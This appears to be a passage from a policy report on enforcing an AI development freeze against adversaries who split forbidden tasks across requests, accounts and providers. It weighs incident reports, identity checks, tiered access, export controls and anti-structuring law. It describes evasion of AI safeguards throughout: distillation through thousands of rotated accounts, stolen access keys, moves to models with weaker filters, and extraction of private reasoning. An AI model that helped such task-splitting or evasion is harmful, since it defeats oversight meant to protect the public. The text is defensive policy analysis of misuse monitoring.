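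OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information publicly available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. If so, the model helped little or no more than a web search would have, except perhaps by saving time. Nobody has published a test that would settle this. A hobbyist or a novelist might ask many of the same questions, which became important only because police were investigating an explosion.

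### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports contain only detected cases, so they are least likely to include the most skilful adversaries, who matter most for a freeze. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The number of bans doesn't show how many such accounts existed, which would be about 1,660 if Anthropic caught half of them and 83,200 if it caught one in a hundred.

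Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes those in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, and states that they are not typical misuse, so their proportions cannot be used to estimate how often people split tasks or how often splitting works. The choice may also reflect a company's interests. Anthropic has long supported controls on chip exports to China, and in February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. Outsiders should want more evidence than the company's word, though this interest does not make its figures wrong. The National (2026) quotes one social media user who dismissed the September report as more claims "that cannot be verified".

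Some of the claims have outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft described the same method of theft that Anthropic later attributed to a Russian espionage group. In 2023, journalists had reported on a surveillance product very similar to one that Anthropic found a customer building. Unlike the 2025 espionage report, the September report includes technical traces for many cases, which other companies can compare with their own records.

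The absence of reported cases is also hard to interpret. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Claude Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may have kept adversaries away. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, so it was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers. Some misuse may also have gone undetected.

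Outside tips could help estimate how many operations providers miss. Two of the nine influence operations in the September report were found through such tips, one from researchers who track the Russian Wagner group and the other from OpenAI. Suppose outsiders independently found 20 operations on a service, and the provider already knew about 5 of them. Its detection rate would be about 25%, so if it had found 100 operations in total, roughly 400 would exist. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate would be too low if outsiders and the provider both tended to find the most conspicuous operations, which seems likely, but it would be better than having no estimate of the total.

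Anthropic searched 30 days of biology-related activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search shows how much innocent work surrounds the worrying cases, but only among accounts that Anthropic could connect to such institutions.

### Detection after the answers have left

Providers caught many of these operations using evidence that a filter on single requests lacks, such as payment details, the timing of traffic, tips from other companies and the adversary's careless statements. The incidents support Sun and colleagues' advice to look for evidence beyond the requests. They also suggest that monitoring can work better in practice than in the laboratory test with matched requests, at least against adversaries who make mistakes.

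Such evidence often arrives too late to stop the harm. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local computers with a local model, so the ban did not affect it. A developer also cannot recall answers that have been copied. Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, according to Anthropic's June letter. At that rate, it needed less than six hours to collect as many as DeepSeek had in the whole campaign disclosed in February.

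Bans also lose their effect quickly. After Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to another group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's second *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes automated systems that register new accounts and exploit free trials. Adversaries can also pose as legitimate customers. One political hacker in Anthropic's September report ran a campaign for a month on stolen access keys, which mixed the hacker's requests with those of the keys' owners. Monitoring that gives established accounts less scrutiny would have focused on the wrong accounts.

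Preventive filters worked better where the subject itself was restricted. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards hampered Zhipu so much that it gave up trying to copy the model's abilities in that field. Anthropic's biology filters limited a bird flu researcher to its weakest models, which the company estimated gave mostly clerical help. But Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker. One provider's filter can push an adversary towards a less useful model, but this gives little protection if a rival offers a model that is nearly as good.

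A provider can also make its answers less useful for training a copy of its model, without having to identify the adversary. Claude now shows users a summary of its private reasoning, which is worse training material than the original, and the final answer is unaffected. Google uses defences that can reduce the performance of models trained on Gemini's output. These measures affect honest customers less than refusals would, but they do not help against somebody who wants the answer itself, such as a working piece of training software.

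Distillation is probably the easiest form of forbidden AI development to detect, because it usually takes many exchanges, far more than research assistance does. A team of 50 engineers who each sent 200 requests a day would send 10,000 in total, about 0.3% of Alibaba's daily peak, and their traffic would look much like that of any software company. Anthropic gives no separate count for the research help that Alibaba received. If Alibaba had asked only for that help, and through fewer accounts, it might have escaped notice.

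Late detection can still deter a company if someone can punish it. Anthropic can close accounts, but it has little power over a developer in China. If Anthropic counted exchanges the same way in June and September, more than 120 million of the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba came after the period covered by its letter to the senators.

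## Identity checks, tiered access and laws against splitting

Providers can check who people are before serving them and control who receives the answers, which gives them the kind of evidence that exposed many of these operations. Sun and colleagues proved that requests alone are not enough evidence. Governments can also make splitting itself a crime, as the United States does with cash deposits.

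### Making accounts harder to multiply

An identity check ties an account to a person. The user typically photographs a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. The provider can then collect all of that person's requests in one history, which the account monitor of Brown and colleagues needs. Checks on organisations can also cover a user's colleagues. When OpenAI announced such checks, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that they would tie each developer to a single organisation.

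Identity checks mainly make extra accounts more expensive. Suppose each verified identity costs an adversary $200. The 25,000 accounts in Alibaba's distillation campaign of April to June would then have cost $5 million. A team of 50 engineers who want help with research needs only 50 accounts, which would cost $10,000. Identity checks are therefore a much bigger obstacle to distillation than to getting help with research.

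Payment details and past behaviour are easier to check. A provider can look for a bank card that pays for several accounts, or give more freedom to accounts with a long, clean record. Relying on past behaviour disadvantages newcomers, such as students in the first week of a course, because they have no record yet.

Providers can also limit particular features for new accounts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one such limit for accounts that reach Claude through other software. New accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping Claude's private reasoning, which closes a known route for extracting that reasoning. Existing accounts keep the feature until later models come out. Anthropic expects the change to disrupt only a few customers' software, so it burdens honest users far less than a cap on requests would.

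No single provider can link a user's accounts at several companies. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. American banks can go further by sharing suspicions of money laundering, and the law protects them from lawsuits when they follow its rules. AI companies have no comparable protection designed for them. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because one provider's false alarm could shut an innocent person out of every service.

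### The access programmes of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now use identity checks mainly to decide who gets weaker safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added further tiers in April. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the three levels the program had by mid-year: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests. Approval is not automatic, and a customer can't buy access to the top level.

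Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
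| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants for the higher tiers must show that security testing is their real occupation. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent client work. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

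Both companies also restrict who may receive the answers. OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling access or passing it on to outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients. Under the arrangement it approves, the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. These are the closest existing rules to a ban on pooling, but they rely heavily on customers' honesty because neither company can see what two approved firms tell each other.

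The biology programmes are similar. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission and for a named person who watches for misuse by insiders. The institution must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop its own programme for life scientists and has enrolled the first participants.

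The companies' programme documents do not report how many applicants were approved or rejected, or how many approved users were later caught misusing a model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for its wider cybersecurity programme, states that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Anthropic wrote on an earlier version of its programme page that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Outsiders can't tell how often the checks let in people who misuse a model or turn away eligible applicants. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards interrupt users of its coding agent about 60% less often per session than before. But part of that improvement comes from allowing everyone to search for software vulnerabilities, so it is weak evidence of the value of identity checks.

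Neither company has a programme of this kind for AI development, and one would be harder to design. A security tester can show a contract from the owner of the system being tested. Under a freeze, nobody could authorise work that advances AI, so applicants would have to prove that their work did not advance it. A biologist who trains small models could perhaps show a grant, but an ordinary software company would have little evidence to offer.

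Identity checks may be more useful for finding the people a freeze is meant to restrict. MIRI's drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a government to register. Providers could then review those people's requests more closely, including any from private accounts that had passed an identity check. The register would miss newcomers to the field, whom a capable frozen model would help most.

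### Tools that return only a finished result

A provider can also let people benefit from a model without letting them talk to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic's scanning product therefore runs Mythos 5 in the background. Customers submit code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask the model for anything else. Anthropic's partners are building similar products.

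This is a strong defence against split tasks, because the user can't choose the parts. Someone with a hundred accounts would still get only lists of flaws and repairs. The provider also doesn't need to guess anyone's purpose from a conversation.

The disadvantage is that each product does only one job. Under a freeze, governments could permit tools that translate documents or check invoices and forbid general assistants. But a programming assistant has to accept almost any instruction to be useful, and programming is the help AI developers want most. A rule strict enough to work would therefore deprive everyone of one of the most valuable uses of existing models.

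### The US government and access to models

In 2026 the US government also began to influence who could use the strongest models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It directs three agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing.

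Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

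Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. It had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The episode shows that a large provider knows little about most of its users, and that a rule based on identity can cut off people it doesn't target if the checks are not already in place.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models. The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

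The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had never before treated access to a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests it may not have had it already. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. A freeze meant to keep foreign developers away from American models would need a firmer legal basis.

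OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely after the administration agreed in July. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to a CNBC report reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

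*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's framework is voluntary in name only, since every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes the administration, but the sequence of events supports its description. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it, and it was still secret when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* in October.

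These measures control who can use a model and when, but not what approved users ask it to do. On their own, they would not stop an approved company from splitting a forbidden task.

### How the law treats split payments

Financial law is the closest tested comparison, where governments have tried for decades to stop people from splitting transactions to avoid a rule. American banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. If a bank knows that one person is behind several deposits on the same day, it adds them together, so two deposits of $6,000 lead to a report.

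Splitting a sum to avoid the report is a separate crime called structuring, which Congress created in 1986. It applies even if the money is lawful, and carries up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

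European Union law relies less on intent. Under the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, a bank must check the identity of an occasional customer whose transaction reaches €15,000, in one operation or several that appear linked. A 2024 regulation, which applies from July 2027, lowers the general threshold to €10,000. The regulation defines linked transactions as those with a similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant features in common, within a certain period.

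Under these rules, FinCEN received about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that law enforcement had looked up only about 5% of the cash reports filed since 2014. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports in 2017 led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The group wants fewer reports, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so its figure probably understates the reports' value, but most reports still concern people whom nobody ever investigates.

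Innocent people have also lost money. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined structuring investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Of the 278 in which the source of the money was clear, 252, or 91%, involved legal income. In one well-known case, the IRS seized almost $33,000 in 2013 from Carole Hinders, who ran a restaurant in Iowa, because she kept her deposits below $10,000. She said her mother had told her that this saved the bank paperwork. The government dropped the case the following year. The IRS then largely stopped seizing legal money for structuring alone, and Congress wrote that limit into law in 2019.

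A law against splitting AI tasks could easily go wrong in the same way. Programmers learn to divide large problems into small ones, and orchestration software does it automatically, so a divided task is even weaker evidence of guilt than a series of small deposits. Such a law would require proof of purpose, which mostly comes from emails, witnesses and project plans. It could deter a company with many employees and assets in the country, since any of its staff might report it, but it would not help a provider decide whether to answer a request.

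### Why answers cannot be added up

The comparison with banking fails mainly because money can be added up. Two deposits of $6,000 make $12,000 regardless of who made them or why, but how much an answer contributes to a forbidden task depends on what other answers the person already has.

Suppose that a regulator tried to apply the $10,000 rule to the robot builder. It might count each of the three answers, on batteries, motors and sensors, as a third of a robot and require a report when a user reaches one whole robot:

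$$\tfrac13+\tfrac13+\tfrac13=1.$$

The builder would trigger a report, as intended. But so would a cyclist who asked three different questions about batteries, even though battery advice alone is not enough to build a robot. Somebody who already understood motors could build the robot with a score of only two thirds. Weighting the answers differently would not fix this, because a second answer about batteries may add nothing while a first one about sensors completes the project.

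A bank also has more information for linking transactions than an AI provider has for linking requests. The EU's definition of linked transactions relies on their origin, destination and purpose. A bank usually knows a transfer's origin and destination, and often asks about its purpose. An AI provider knows only which account sent a request.

Some measures of AI use can be added up, such as the number of requests, the computation they use and the money spent. A government could require providers to report any group of linked accounts that sends more than 100,000 requests a day. That rule would have covered Alibaba's campaign at its peak of nearly three million a day, if someone had linked the accounts. It would miss the 50 engineers, who send about 10,000 a day. Lowering the threshold to include them would also include many ordinary software companies, and the reports might go unread, like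 those about cash.

### Privacy and the people left out

Every measure that identifies users also puts their privacy at risk. A record of someone's questions can reveal an illness, a legal problem or an employer's plans, and a leak is much worse if the record is linked to a passport. Businesses worry about this too. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards, and admits that it has lost goodwill over the policy. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of the model because of this policy, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order*.

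To address this, Anthropic is building a system that stores the records on computers the customer controls. The system still checks for misuse automatically, and by default the customer's own staff review anything suspicious. This protects an honest bank or hospital well, but it is less reassuring if the customer is the adversary, because the customer would be reviewing itself. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data retention, so there is no stored history to search for split tasks.

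Verification also excludes people with good reasons for their work. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers, and a testing firm founded six months ago may not qualify for them either. At its release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, started with business customers in the United States. A university laboratory in Kenya could be as trustworthy as any of these organisations and still not get access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers.

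The companies reply that these people can still use the ordinary models, and that more precise filters reduce the need for special access. Anthropic also lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. These are reasonable answers for a commercial service with competitors, but under a freeze a rejection could end a legitimate project. Applicants would therefore need a right of appeal to someone other than the provider, which can now withdraw access at its sole discretion.

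### Stolen identities, states and rival services

An identity check proves little if somebody else is using the account, so the companies have tightened their login rules. Since September, individual members of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace access keys at least every seven days, and will ban long-lived keys from 15 December. Under the seven-day rule, the political hacker who ran a month-long campaign with stolen keys would have needed at least five sets.

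Such rules do not help if the owner of the identity cooperates. An employee of an approved company can pass on answers, and a consultant can ask questions for a client without mentioning the client. Limits on the number of approved users make this easier to investigate, since if a company has 75 named users, there are only 75 people to question. OpenAI's requirement of a named person who watches for insider misuse serves the same purpose. None of these measures would catch a company whose managers organised the scheme.

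A government can get past identity checks more easily than a criminal group can, because it can issue genuine passports and set up real businesses. The rule that a small testing firm must be at least a year old would only delay it. Cooperation with intelligence agencies is probably the best response, because they may know that a respectable company is a front. This is one advantage of the joint reviews for Specialized Access. But it also gives the cooperating government influence over who may do research, and outsiders can do little to scrutinize its decisions if it keeps its criteria secret.

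Even if one provider's checks were perfect, an adversary could send some requests to a second service, or move there entirely, as Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards hindered it. A law could require the same checks from every provider in a country, and an international agreement could extend them to other countries. But someone would still have to compare the records of every service to find tasks split between them. A central database of the questions people ask AI models would be far more intrusive than FinCEN's database of cash reports, and a very attractive target for spies.

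### Models that anyone can download

These checks don't apply to open-weight models already in circulation, because people can run them without an account and nobody can recall the copies. A government could outlaw certain uses for everyone, including people with downloaded models, but it would have no provider records to help enforce the law. It would have to rely on ordinary investigation and whatever control it has over large clusters of chips.

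The value of restricting hosted models therefore depends on how far ahead of open-weight models they are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The *International AI Safety Report* of the following month gave an upper limit of a year, which is compatible with that estimate. The best open-weight models were still some months behind in December 2026. The lag in a particular skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, can also be longer than the average across many tests.

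Anthropic aims to process a Red Team application in two weeks. That is about 15% of the time in which approved defenders have an advantage if the gap is three months, but only 4% if it is a year. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, it said it wanted to let them repair important software before models with similar abilities became widely available. A few months can be enough for that, and the repairs last after the restriction stops being effective.

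The same few months help a ban on capability advancement less, because delaying AI research does not repair anything by itself. If a freeze also stopped the training of new open-weight models, restricting the strongest hosted models could matter for years, but only if they were clearly better at AI research than the open-weight ones. If an open-weight model were just as good, as GLM-5.3 was on DeCompBench's split tasks, checking the identity of every user of the hosted models would achieve very little.
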